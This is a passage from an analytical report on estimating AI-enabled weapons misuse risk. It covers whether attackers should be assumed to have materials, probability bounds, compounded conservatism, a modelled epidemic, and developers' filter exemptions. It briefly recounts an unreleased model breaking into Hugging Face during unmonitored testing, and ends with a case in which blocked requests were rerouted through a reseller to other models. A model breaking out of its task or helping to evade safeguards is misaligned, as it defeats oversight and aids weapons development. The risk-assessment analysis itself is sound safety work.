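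The main difficulty with whole-chain analysis is that a developer can test only some stages and has to guess the rest. Multiplying several guesses gives a small number that looks more exact than it is. The stages also affect one another, since a model that explains a procedure may help its user fix mistakes in the laboratory. If an assessor treats the stages as unrelated, the final probability will be too low.

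Peppin and colleagues mainly recommended research into the links between the stages. That research would be valuable, but most of the results will arrive after a developer with a finished model has had to decide whether to release it.

### Is it prudent to ignore materials?

For a developer deciding whether to put safeguards on a model, I think the prudent answer is usually to ignore materials.

The developer controls its own safeguards but has almost no control over who has which materials. If it wrongly assumes that an attacker has the materials, some users lose access to useful answers, but the opposite mistake could lead to a mass-casualty attack.

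Scientists are often the users who lose out, because biologists ask many of the questions that safeguards block. Anthropic vets some customers and lets them use its models without the filters, and a single large life sciences company can have up to 10,000 such exemptions. OpenAI's models give the general public only high-level answers on some sensitive topics, such as virology experiments, and in 2025 the company was working on fuller access for vetted institutions. If barriers to materials were strong enough to stop the attackers in question, these restrictions would burden researchers while protecting hardly anyone.

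The assumption does misdirect effort when someone uses it to decide where to spend money, because it leaves out the benefit of controls on materials. A government that relied on it to choose between restricting models and screening orders would always favour restricting models. OpenAI avoids this mistake in the same post on biology by calling for stronger screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA and better early detection of new pathogens.

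If a developer comparing nuclear and biological weapons counts access to materials as a barrier for nuclear weapons but assumes it away for biological ones, it will tend to find that biological weapons are the bigger problem, partly because of how it set up the comparison. They may well be the bigger problem, but to show this the developer has to treat materials the same way in both cases.

### When a barrier may count

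An assessor may count a barrier if it is maintained, it has been tested, and AI does not weaken it. Otherwise, the assessor should assume it away.

A barrier is maintained if a particular body is responsible for keeping it working. A licensing authority can do this for a restricted substance, but nobody does it for high prices or equipment shortages, which can end when a manufacturer finds a cheaper method. The barrier also has to be operating in the case at hand. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time, and that its chief scientist explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

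Testing gives the assessor a failure rate to use instead of an impression that a barrier is difficult to overcome. OpenAI aims to identify, for each of its safeguards, a measure of how well it works and a level it must reach. An assessor can apply the same approach to barriers run by others. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each measure of risk with a measure of control, so that when a model reaches a given capability, the controls must reach a given standard. They also point out that controls may need updating when outside threats change, even if the model stays the same, so an old test is weak evidence.

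The last condition is the hardest to satisfy. The need for hands-on skill, which counted in o1's favour, is a poor barrier because later models may help people correct their mistakes in the laboratory. AI can also affect access to materials. OpenAI's biological tests cover whether a system can use connected tools to order materials, and Anthropic's threshold covers help with obtaining a weapon as well as making one. In cyber misuse, capability and access are barely separate, since a model that is good at finding and exploiting weaknesses can gain access itself.

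| Barrier | Does someone maintain it? | Has someone tested it? | Does AI weaken it? | May it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State controls on fissile material | Yes | Regulators assess sites against a design-basis threat | Hard to establish outside classified work | If a government can confirm that AI does not weaken it |
| Licensing of a restricted input | Yes | Varies by country and input | Possibly | If recent tests included actors with AI help |
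| Hands-on laboratory skill | No | In part | Probably | No |
| Price and scarcity of equipment | No | Rarely | Possibly | No |
| Security of a target's computers | Yes | Often | Yes | Not against a model that can break in |

Under this rule, a developer cannot justify excluding nuclear weapons on its own, because it needs classified information to check the third condition. Anthropic's work with the Department of Energy could supply the missing evidence. OpenAI has said it will consult US national security officials on the same question.

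A barrier that the assessor counts can still fail, so the assessor should use the failure rate from the tests and give the result with and without the barrier. The assessor should also note what would be a reason to stop counting it. OpenAI's governance framework already calls for a similar note on the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold.

The tests also have to involve the right kind of actor. In the running example, one of the two graduates has a non-technical job at a licensed site. The licensing authority may be very good at turning away outside applicants, but a test of that doesn't show whether someone who already works at the site could get the materials. The relevant barrier for this graduate is the site's control over its own stock, and the assessor may count it only if someone has tested it against an employee.

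## Calculating what the assumption bounds

If an assessor assumes that an attacker has the materials, the estimate will be too high unless every capable attacker could get them. The size of the overestimate depends on the share of capable attackers who have the materials.

Consider everyone who attempts a certain kind of attack in a certain period. Let C stand for having the capability and M for having the materials. P(C) is the share of these people who have the capability, and P(M given C) is the share of the capable ones who also have the materials. The share who have both is:

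P(C and M) = P(C) × P(M given C)

An assessor who grants materials to everyone sets P(M given C) to 1, which leaves P(C) as the estimate. This exceeds the true share by an inflation factor:

P(C) ÷ P(C and M) = 1 ÷ P(M given C)

If half of the capable attackers have the materials, the estimate is twice the true figure, and if one in a hundred has them, it is 100 times the true figure. The estimate can never be lower than the true figure, so P(C) is an upper bound on the share of attackers who have both the capability and the materials.

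An assessor who cannot rule out the capability may also assume it. The estimated share is then 1, and the inflation factor rises to 1 ÷ P(C and M).

Neither version alone bounds the overall likelihood of an attack. To estimate that likelihood, the assessor has to multiply the share by the number of attempts per year and by the chance that someone with both capability and materials succeeds. If the assessor underestimates either number, the final figure can be too low despite the generous assumption about materials. The assumption also doesn't bound severity.

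### Three estimates for the running example

The two science graduates in the running example already have the restricted input, so the calculation has to cover similar teams that may not have it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 such teams attempt an attack. With the model's help, 100 have the capability, so P(C) is 0.10. Only 20 have the input, so P(M) is 0.02.

| What the assessor assumes | Teams with both, out of 1,000 | Probability |
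|---|---|---|
| Every team has the input | 100 | 0.10 |
| Capability and materials are independent | 2 | 0.002 |
| Nothing about how the two are related | At most 20 | At most 0.02 |

Under independence, a capable team is no more or less likely than any other to have the input, so the assessor can multiply 0.10 by 0.02 and get 2 teams in 1,000 with both. That is a strong assumption, because people with scientific training more often work in places that stock restricted inputs, which would push the number above 2. For example, if a quarter of the teams with the input were capable, 5 in 1,000 would have both.

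The last row needs no claim of this kind. The number of teams with both cannot exceed the number with the input, which is 20, or the number with the capability, which is 100. The smaller of the two is therefore a ceiling:

P(C and M) ≤ min(P(C), P(M))

This is the Fréchet upper bound. The lower bound here is zero, because the 20 teams with the input could all be among the 900 that lack the capability. The true probability is therefore between 0 and 0.02. Assuming that everyone has the input overstates the probability at least fivefold, and fiftyfold if having the capability and having the input are independent.

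The Fréchet bound improves on the joint-availability assumption only when materials are scarcer than capability. If 300 of the 1,000 teams had the materials, the smaller group would be the 100 capable teams, and the bound would be 0.10 again. A better count of who has materials would not help an assessor in that position, who would need to find out how many of the capable teams also have them.

The same rule works for any number of requirements. If an attack needs six things, its probability cannot exceed that of the least likely one, so a single barrier with a well-measured failure rate can cap the estimate for the whole attack. Multiplying all six probabilities usually gives a much lower figure, but that figure is justified only if we know how the steps depend on one another. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that simple methods for assigning probabilities to the arguments in a safety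 case often rest on doubtful assumptions of independence.

### The same people, with the AI system

The Fréchet bound holds only if P(C) and P(M) describe the same people over the same period, in a world where those people can use the AI system.

Suppose that the 2% came from a survey of science graduates. People planning an attack might look for jobs that give them access to the input, and 8% of them might have it. The bound would then be 0.08. The 2% could also have come from a study of real attackers done before the AI system existed. If the system has since helped more of them get the input, that figure is out of date. In either case, an assessor who used the 2% would mistake a number that is too low for an upper bound.

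Righetti ran into the first problem when estimating how many capable people would overcome the practical obstacles to a biological attack. A forecasting survey had asked how likely a science graduate would be to obtain a particular restricted input. The median expert put it at about 10% if the law did not require suppliers to screen orders. Righetti needed the rate for graduates who had already succeeded at the laboratory work. They are probably more able or persistent than average, so Righetti treated 10% as a lower limit.

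Sampling error matters too. If testers see 2 successes in 100 attempts to get past a control, the observed rate is 2%, but the true rate could easily be higher. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 6%, so an assessor who wants a cautious bound should use 0.06.

### How the assumption can understate uplift

An assessor who overstates the risk both with and without AI does not necessarily overstate the difference between them. Suppose that capability and materials are independent, and that an AI system raises the share of attackers with the capability from 0.10 to 0.12 and the share with the materials from 0.10 to 0.50.

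| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers with both | 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Estimate if everyone has materials | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

An assessor who assumes that every attacker has materials estimates that the share of fully equipped attackers rises from 0.10 to 0.12, when it actually rises from 0.01 to 0.06. Both estimates are upper bounds on the true shares, but the estimated gain of 0.02 is smaller than the true gain of 0.05. The assessor sees an increase of a fifth, when the true share has grown sixfold.

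The assessor wrongly counts people as dangerous when they have the capability but lack the materials. Out of 1,000 attackers, 90 were in this group before the AI system and 60 afterwards. The other 30 are part of the real increase, but the assessor had already counted them as dangerous in the baseline without AI. The assumption understates uplift whenever an AI system shrinks this group, whether or not capability and materials are independent.

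If the system had no effect on access to materials, the error would go the other way. With access fixed at 0.1, the share with both would rise only from 0.010 to 0.012. The true gain would be 0.002, a tenth of the gain the assessor calculates. The ratio of 1.2 would still be correct, because assuming access inflates the shares before and after by the same factor, which cancels out. An assessor who assumes materials are available can therefore report a ratio with more confidence than a difference, as long as there is evidence that AI leaves P(M given C) unchanged.

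That evidence will be especially hard to find for cyberattacks, where the counterpart of materials is access to the target's systems. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine kinds of attack and estimates four factors for each: the number of attackers, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. All four contributed to the increase in risk from AI, and none dominated across the scenarios. The models also split attacks into 14 types of activity, and gaining initial access was among the three that AI helped most. An assessor who assumed that access from the start would therefore exclude one of the activities where uplift is most likely to be found.

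These results are weak evidence of how large the effects are. Nine human experts estimated them for one of the scenarios, and language models standing in for experts did so on a larger scale. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The results are more useful as a warning that AI can change several factors at once.

### Compounded conservatism

An assessor who assumes the materials are available has usually made other cautious choices too, perhaps high estimates of the number of attackers and their skill. Even if each choice is sensible by itself, the combined result can be far too high.

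*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) describes how conservative estimates compound when a risk is the product of several uncertain quantities. An assessor might use the 95th percentile of each quantity, which is the value it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. If the quantities are independent, the product of these values is above the 95th percentile of the overall risk, because the quantities are unlikely to all be that high at once.

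The size of the effect is easiest to calculate for lognormal quantities, whose logarithms follow a normal distribution. Assessors often use the lognormal distribution for numbers that could be wrong by a large factor in either direction. On the logarithmic scale, the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median. Multiplying n factors means adding their logarithms, so if the factors have equal spreads, the product of their cautious values lies n × 1.645 single-factor standard deviations above the median of the total. But the standard deviation of the total grows only with √n, because high and low values partly cancel, so the cautious product lies √n × 1.645 of the total's own standard deviations above its median.

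| Factors, each at its 95th percentile | Percentile of the product | Overstatement of the product's true 95th percentile, if each factor's 95th percentile is ten times its median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | None |
| 2 | 99th | About 4 times |
| 4 | 99.95th | 100 times |

With four factors, an assessor who meant to accept a 1 in 20 chance of underestimating the risk has accepted a 1 in 2,000 chance.

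The two right-hand columns correspond to two measures that Cullen (1994) compared in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*: the percentile at which the cautious product falls, and the ratio between that product and the value at the intended percentile. Cullen applied them to simple products and five published simulations, and found that conservatism compounded dramatically in some cases and much less in others.

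One reason for the variation is that a single factor may account for most of the uncertainty. If one factor's 95th percentile is a hundred times its median and another's is only twice its median, multiplying the two 95th percentiles gives about the 97th percentile of the product, which is less than twice the product's 95th percentile. Another reason is dependence between factors. If factors always rise and fall together, they all reach their 95th percentiles at once, so multiplying those values gives the product's 95th percentile.

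Assuming that everyone has the materials is more extreme than using a 95th percentile, because it sets P(M given C) to the highest possible value. In the running example, if capability and materials are independent, this assumption multiplies the estimate by 50 before the assessor makes any other cautious assumption.

Regulators of cancer-causing chemicals argued about the same problem in the 1980s. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, pointed out that doubling each of five independent factors overstates a risk 32-fold. They criticised the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for choosing the cautious option at nearly every step. Some of its estimates assumed that a person spent their whole life at the most polluted spot, never leaving even for work or school, which hardly anyone does.

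Nichols and Zeckhauser were more concerned about distorted priorities than about exaggeration. Officials could still rank risks correctly if every estimate were too high by the same factor, but some estimates contain many more cautious assumptions than others. The EPA once gave high priority to benzene from one type of chemical plant, based on early emissions figures about five times higher than its final ones. A developer could similarly misrank risks by assuming that attackers have both materials and luck for biological weapons, but only materials for chemical ones.

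Another critique, *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, argued that the EPA's guidance for Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up contaminated land, required far more protection than the criteria for acceptable risk that the agency had already set.

*Revising the Revisionists* (1989) questioned whether risk assessment was systematically conservative, and whether that would be a serious problem if it were. An assessor can be cautious about every factor in a calculation and still miss a route to harm. Similarly, in AI misuse, an upper bound for one kind of attacker and weapon does not cover all of them.

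An assessor can limit the compounding by openly making one cautious assumption and using realistic ranges for everything else. Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation to combine such ranges. A computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from its range and multiplies the values together. The results form a distribution, from which the assessor can read the 95th percentile.

### Righetti's model of a deliberate epidemic

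Righetti's model can show how much the assumption about materials affects a published estimate. The model multiplies six parameters, most of which Righetti estimated separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and others.

The table gives the central values. Where it lists two, the second is for the scenario in which AI systems coach people in laboratory work and operational planning.

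| Parameter | Biology doctorates | Science bachelor's degrees | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with this background who could pay for the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| O: share of those who would overcome real-world obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R: people per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |
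| E: chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D: deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

L is a joint-availability estimate, because Righetti defines it as the chance of success for someone who already has the equipment and faces no interference from the police. It also depends on how long people would keep trying. In the forecasting survey, the median estimate of a science graduate's chance of success rose from 0.8% after three months of work to 7% after twelve. But Righetti estimated that only about 8% of the people willing to work for one month would continue for a year.

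O reintroduces the materials. It covers obtaining the inputs, setting up a laboratory, avoiding detection and releasing the virus, so it includes part of execution as well as P(M given C). Righetti estimated it from several rough comparisons. A database of violent groups and individuals records 581 attempts to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, of which 263 succeeded. Of the 48 attempts by individuals seeking biological agents, 10 (21%) succeeded. Successes are probably easier to find in public records than failures, so these rates may be too high. Righetti raised the estimate for the model above the rate for novices in general, because anyone who reaches this stage has already succeeded at difficult laboratory work.

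The summary table in Righetti's report labels O as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the body of the report defines it as the share who get through. The published figures fit the definition in the body. Using that definition, multiplying the central values gives an annual likelihood of 0.16% without the AI capabilities and 1.1% with them, close to the published 0.15% and 1.05%. If O were the share who are caught or stopped, the results would be 0.18% and 2.7%, and the second is far from the published figure.

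The value of O is also somewhat uncertain. For the two less trained groups, the report's tables give either 26% or 33%, while the text mentions 50%. At 50%, the likelihood in the AI scenario would be about 2% a year, nearly twice the published estimate.

### How AI changes the result

In the AI scenario, the number of people who could make the virus and overcome the obstacles rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the annual likelihood of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people have no doctorate in biology, and Righetti thinks people without one are much less likely to try.

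Part of the increase in likelihood comes from motivation. Righetti assumed that people in the two less trained groups would be twice as likely to try if they knew that AI improved their chances. Without this doubling, the central values give about 0.7% a year instead of 1.1%. Assuming that materials are available would not make up for overlooking this effect, because motivation changes the number of attempts.

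The effects of changing different parameters also multiply. When Righetti raised only the laboratory success rate of science graduates, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When only their willingness to try rose, to one in a million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. With both changes, expected deaths exceeded 100,000.

A further scenario adds AI help in identifying more dangerous viruses. The likelihood of an epidemic rises only slightly more, to 1.3% a year, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 a year to 52,000, largely because Righetti raised the assumed deaths per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million. A bound on likelihood alone would reflect little of this increase in expected deaths.

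### Removing the operational barrier

Setting O to 100% for everyone shows what happens if an assessor assumes there is no operational barrier. This goes slightly further than granting materials, because it also assumes that nobody detects the attacker and that the release works.

| | Without the AI capabilities | With them | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual likelihood, barrier in place | 0.16% | 1.1% | About 1 percentage point |
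| Annual likelihood, barrier removed | 0.34% | 3.8% | About 3.5 percentage points |
| Inflation factor | 2.1 | 3.3 | |

These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying Righetti's central values. The inflation factor is much smaller than the 50 in the running example because Righetti thinks a fair share of the people who could do the laboratory work would also get past the other obstacles. If that is right, an assessor who assumes materials are available here exaggerates the likelihood by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the rest of the model.

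The inflation factor is higher with AI, even though O has the same values in both scenarios. Without AI, people with biology doctorates account for about three-quarters of the risk, and the operational barrier stops only a third of them. With AI, they account for about a fifth. Most of the risk then comes from people with less training, and the barrier stops about three-quarters of them. AI changes who the capable people are, which changes P(M given C) for the whole group. An assessor who left the barrier out of the calculation would overstate the increase due to AI more than threefold.

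This depends on Righetti's decision to leave O unchanged in a scenario that includes AI help with operations. Righetti reasoned that such help would raise people's chances, but that the newly capable people would be less able on average than those who could succeed without AI. He expected the two effects to roughly cancel, but nobody has measured either. If AI helped more with operations than Righetti assumed, the true increase would be larger, but the annual likelihood could not exceed 3.8% with the other values unchanged.

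The Fréchet bound would not lower that ceiling. In all three groups, fewer people could make the virus than could overcome the other obstacles, so the smaller probability is L. Only evidence about the overlap could lower it, such as how often people who can do the laboratory work would fail to overcome the other obstacles.

### What the reviewers thought

The six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the model gave a median annual likelihood of 0.1% (interval 0.01% to 1%) without the AI capabilities and 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) with them. The experts alone gave medians of 0.2% and 0.6%, so they expected AI to triple the likelihood, while Righetti expected a sevenfold increase. They also expected a smaller rise in the number of people able to carry out the work, from 75,000 to 350,000.

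The similar medians support Righetti's estimates only moderately, because the reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before they gave their own estimates. They could depart from the model in their final answers, and several did. They also disagreed widely with each other, and in some cases two reviewers' 90% ranges for the same parameter did not overlap. Their uncertainty grew with each step towards actual harm. The typical range spanned a factor of about ten for the number of potential attackers, a hundred for the likelihood of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.

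### Taking the high end of every range

Righetti's intervals also show how strongly conservative assumptions can compound. Suppose an assessor took the upper end of Righetti's 90% range for each of the first five parameters, in every group, without the AI capabilities. Multiplying these values gives 0.44 epidemics a year, or one every two to three years. That is about 30 times the 95th percentile of Righetti's simulation with the full ranges, which was 1.4% a year. If the assessor also took the upper end for deaths, the result would be about 4.4 million expected deaths a year, compared with 35,000 at the simulation's 95th percentile.

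The historical record is enough to reject the higher figure. At 0.44 a year, we would expect about 22 such epidemics in the past fifty years, but Righetti found no case of terrorists causing one. Murray and colleagues note that the absence of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on the risk, and this bound does not depend on any assumption about who has materials. If the annual likelihood had been constant, fifty years without an event would put it below about 6% with 95% confidence.

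That bound is too loose to distinguish between the estimates under discussion. At an annual probability of 0.15%, the chance of seeing no such epidemic in fifty years is 93%, and at 1% it is 61%. The record also comes almost entirely from before attackers had capable AI systems to help them.

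## Finding out who has both in the same place

Nobody has measured P(M given C), the share of capable people who also have the materials. Licensing records show who may hold a restricted input, and tests of a model show what its users can learn, but neither shows whether these are the same people. An assessor who wants a better figure than the assumed 1 has to look at particular groups and find out what share of their capable members also have the materials.

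### Four checks

Co-location has four parts that an assessor can check separately:

- Same actor or team: one person has both the capability and the materials, or people who each have one of them are working together.
- Same place or remote reach: the people with the capability can get to the materials, or can direct work on them from elsewhere.
- Same period: they have both at once, or can keep one until they get the other.
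- Usable amount and condition: there is enough of the material, in a state they can work with.

An actor who fails any of these checks does not have capability and materials together. In the running example, one of the two graduates has a non-technical job at a licensed site. The two friends are a team and live in the same city as the input. But if the one with the job resigns in March and they first get a capable model in June, they pass the timing check only if they took the input before the resignation and it still works.

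The check on condition also applies to capability. Someone with only a weak model, or with a strong one that refuses the relevant questions, may have access to AI but lack the capability the scenario assumes.

The answers can change. A novice who has no premises today could rent some next year, so an assessment meant to stay valid for two years should list what would change each "no" to a "yes".

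### One barrier or two

Regulators of radioactive sources already have a legal test for when separate items count as together. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *10 CFR Part 37* (2013), a set of US security rules, defines material as "aggregated" if breaching a single physical barrier would give access to at least a "category 2" quantity of it. The commission took its category 1 and category 2 thresholds from the International Atomic Energy Agency and considers both quantities significant enough to need extra protection. *Physical Protection of Byproduct Material* (2013), the commission's notice announcing the rules, gives their purpose as preventing theft or diversion.

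Suppose a hospital has two sources, each at 60% of the category 2 threshold. If both are in one locked storeroom, a thief who gets through the door has access to 120% of the threshold, so the rules apply. If each is in its own locked room, the rules don't apply, because no single breach gives access to more than 60%. The distance between the sources doesn't affect whether the rules apply. A table of quantities published by NCDHHS, North Carolina's health department, also uses a locked storeroom door as its example of a common barrier.

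An assessor of AI misuse can count how many separate barriers would have to fail before one person had both capability and materials. If two independent barriers each fail once in 100 attempts, both fail together once in 10,000, whereas a single barrier protecting both capability and materials gives up both once in 100. A laboratory might control access to its stock while an AI developer separately controls access to the unrestricted model. If the developer relies on the laboratory's vetting of its own staff, one bad hiring decision defeats both barriers.

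The comparison with radioactive material has limits. Two half-quantities of radioactive material make a full quantity, but having half the skill and half the materials needed for an attack does not make the attack possible, so an assessor has to check separately whether the skill and the materials are sufficient. Physical barriers also do little to separate people from a model they can use over the internet.

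A barrier of this kind does not stop employees whom the site has approved to enter alone. The current rules therefore also require sites to verify every week that category 2 material is still there, a check originally meant to limit how long an insider's theft could go unnoticed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) proposes dropping the weekly check, partly on the grounds that staff use many of these sources daily and would notice a loss. The proposal would not change the definition of "aggregated". The final rule is planned for 31 March 2027, according to a timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

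The commission also wants to stop requiring a new background investigation every ten years for people with unescorted access because, it says, no reinvestigation has led a site to withdraw anyone's access since the requirement took effect in 2013. That could mean approved staff rarely become untrustworthy, or that reinvestigations miss the ones who do. An assessor estimating how often insiders turn to misuse should therefore not assume the rate is zero.

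### Five kinds of actor

The table applies the checks to five groups. The entries are typical cases, and individual members of a group can differ a great deal.

| Group | Same actor or team | Same place or remote reach | Same period | Usable amount and condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff with lawful access | Often one person | Yes, at work | While the job lasts | Depends on what the laboratory does |
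| State programmes | Yes, by recruiting | Yes | For years | Probably |
| Novices without a laboratory | Yes, but with capability only | No | Not yet | No |
| Customers of remote laboratories | Customer and operator, who may not know the purpose | Through the operator | While the account is open | Only what the operator allows |
| Users of AI agents connected to biological tools | User and agent | Software only, unless a laboratory is connected | While access lasts | Designs, not physical material |

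Laboratory staff are the hardest group to generalise about. Most laboratories hold nothing that a mass-casualty attack would need, and people allowed into a building are not necessarily allowed to handle everything in it. An assessor should count only the people with access to the relevant input, who will usually be far fewer than all laboratory staff.

A state can assemble the team it needs without telling the members what they are working on. The Soviet programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive science, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on attempts to misuse the company's models. An assessor who looks only for people with harmful intentions would miss most of the people in such a programme.

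A remote or "cloud" laboratory runs experiments that customers order over the internet. Customers need no premises or equipment of their own, so they may pass the check on place without visiting. They do not control the materials, though, because the operator decides which experiments to accept and can see what customers request. A customer therefore has both capability and materials only if the operator fails to recognise a harmful request or does not review requests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warned that, as laboratories become more automated and open to outside users, AI agents could further reduce the expertise and practical effort that advanced biology requires. The Forum gave no measurements to support this forecast.

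An AI agent is a model that can plan, use software and carry out many steps by itself. The biological tools are mostly specialised programs for analysing or designing biological molecules, and they are hard to use without training in both biology and computing. The Forum expects agents to help non-experts choose a tool, prepare its inputs and interpret its results, and it cites early evaluations in which agents could already do some of this. It also expects agents to help experts design more sophisticated threats.

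All of this increases capability. A design tool produces a file, and someone still has to turn it into a physical thing, which is why the Forum points to screening DNA orders as a remaining safeguard. The assessor should treat the agent as part of the user's team and then ask what materials that team has. If someone connects the agent to an automated laboratory, the answer may change for every user of that system at once.

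### Experts, novices and the people in between

The main argument against assuming that capability and materials are available together is that most people with materials are experts, who need AI least, and the novices who gain most from AI have no materials. If so, an AI system mainly adds capability for people who cannot use it in an attack.

The invented figures below show how much this could matter. They describe 1,000 people equally willing to attempt an attack. Within each group, capability and materials are independent, and AI does not affect access to materials.

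| Group | People | Have materials | Capable without AI | Capable with AI | Extra people with both | Extra if everyone had materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 100 | 50% | 80% | 84% | 2 | 4 |
| Laboratory staff from other fields | 200 | 25% | 10% | 30% | 10 | 40 |
| Novices without a laboratory | 700 | 1% | 1% | 10% | 0.6 | 63 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | | 12.6 | 107 |

The argument works well if we consider only specialists and novices. AI adds 2.6 people with both capability and materials, while an assessor who assumed everyone had materials would count 67, about 25 times too many. The assessor would also attribute nearly all of the increase to novices, when most of it comes from a small improvement among specialists.

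The laboratory staff from other fields weaken the argument. They have access to the materials and general laboratory experience but lack the particular skill, which a model might supply. In this example they account for about four-fifths of the real increase. Including them reduces the overstatement from about 25-fold to 8.5-fold, so the assumption still greatly overstates the increase, but by less than the argument suggests. The argument therefore depends largely on the size of this middle group, and there seems to be no good public count of it.

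It also depends on novices continuing to lack materials. If remote laboratories had already given 5% of novices access to materials instead of 1%, AI would add about 3.2 novices with both capability and materials instead of 0.6. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* holds that physical barriers still matter but are weakening, partly because of insiders, though it does not state how fast.

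Righetti's estimates imply a weaker link between training and access to materials than the table does. Righetti estimates that 67% of people with biology doctorates and 26% of everyone else would overcome the real-world obstacles, a ratio of less than 3 to 1. The table's ratio between specialists and novices is 50 to 1. But Righetti's percentages cover only people who can already do the laboratory work, and the obstacles include more than getting materials.

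The claim that experts need AI least may also be going out of date. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce novel chemical or biological weapons. By September it wrote that it could no longer be certain its current models would not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. That statement doesn't establish that the models do help, but if they do, the people most likely to have materials gain too. If AI raised the share of specialists who are capable from 80% to 90%, instead of to 84%, the increase among specialists in the table would be 5 people instead of 2.

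### Insiders and teams

In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The US Department of Justice concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army biodefence laboratory, had acted alone, and it closed its investigation in 2010. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council found that it was not possible to determine where the spores came from using the scientific evidence alone, and some of Ivins's former colleagues doubted that he was responsible.

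If the investigators were right, one employee passed all four checks through his job. This would disprove any claim that people with both capability and materials never attack, but it would not show that AI makes such attacks more likely, because a specialist in anthrax would have needed little help from a model. If the critics are right, we don't know who had both, and we can learn little about insiders from the case.

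AI matters more for a technician or administrator who has access to a restricted input but lacks the skill to misuse it than for a colleague who already has that skill. Before capable models existed, such a person had to find a skilled partner, and approaching people was dangerous because any of them might go to the police. A model that can supply the missing skill makes the partner unnecessary. AI can therefore increase the number of actors with both skill and materials even if it doesn't change who holds the materials, and it removes an opportunity for the authorities to learn of the plot.

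Groups can also bring capability and materials together by recruiting. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the Tokyo sarin attack, attracted trained chemists and biologists and had the money to equip them, but its attempted biological attacks caused no known casualties. A team can therefore have scientists, premises and money and still fail the check on usable condition. An assessor might overlook that check after seeing the team's budget.

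An assessor should look for evidence that a skilled person and a person with materials are connected, such as through a shared employer, family or political movement, rather than assume they will find each other. If 100 people have only the capability and 20 have only the materials, there are 2,000 possible pairs, but almost none are acquainted, and fewer still share a wish to cause mass casualties.

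### Unfiltered models inside a life-sciences company

Anthropic's exemptions for vetted customers may put capability and materials together by design. According to the February report, one life-sciences company is allowed up to 10,000 exemptions from the biological filters, and a few hundred other users also have exemptions. Anthropic is also willing to provide unfiltered models on isolated government networks to as many people with US Secret or Top Secret clearance as its capacity allows. Millions of people hold such clearances, but the report does not give the number who use the product.

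The people with company exemptions have lawful access to a strong model without filters, and many presumably work in or near laboratories, though Anthropic has not published how many. Some may analyse data and never handle samples, and a company's laboratories may not hold anything suitable for a weapon. So at most 10,000 people at that company have both unfiltered access and suitable materials through this route, and the true number could be far smaller.

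Until November 2025, Anthropic could exempt a whole large organisation. It now exempts individual employees who can show they need it. This should keep unfiltered models away from support staff and scientists in unrelated fields, the group that stood to gain most in the example above. But the employees who need an exemption are probably those who work with sensitive biology, so the share of exempt users who also have materials may have risen even as the number of exempt users fell.

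Anthropic vets these customers manually and has added criteria for judging whether an organisation's activities could increase the risk of harm. It also monitors how they use the models and watches for leaked login credentials. It considers abuse of an exemption unlikely but not implausible, and expects to grant more exemptions over time. The monitoring is a separate barrier because an employee who passes the customer's own vetting is still subject to an outside check. Without it, access to both the capability and the materials would depend heavily on the customer's judgement of its staff.

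Even if all 10,000 people had suitable materials, few would want to use them for an attack. At Righetti's rate of attempts for people with biology doctorates, 10,000 people would make 0.003 attempts a year, or about one every 330 years. That rate is very uncertain. It could be too low here if would-be attackers sought jobs at the company, or too high if the company screens its staff well.

Someone outside the company who stole an employee's login would not be in this group, because they would gain access to the unfiltered model but not to the laboratory. They would pass the check for having capability and materials in the same place only if they had their own materials.

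### The biological cases of September 2026

Anthropic's September report gives more direct evidence about who wants both. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in which people used its models for work that could support biological weapons development. The users were working scientists. All five cases involved getting around the rules that keep Anthropic's services out of certain countries.

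| Case | User | Access to AI | Evidence of materials | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Virologists using a reseller's platform, some with military links | Filters blocked the requests; the reseller later sent such requests to other developers' models | A grant application naming a military institute, then later research documents | How much the other models helped |
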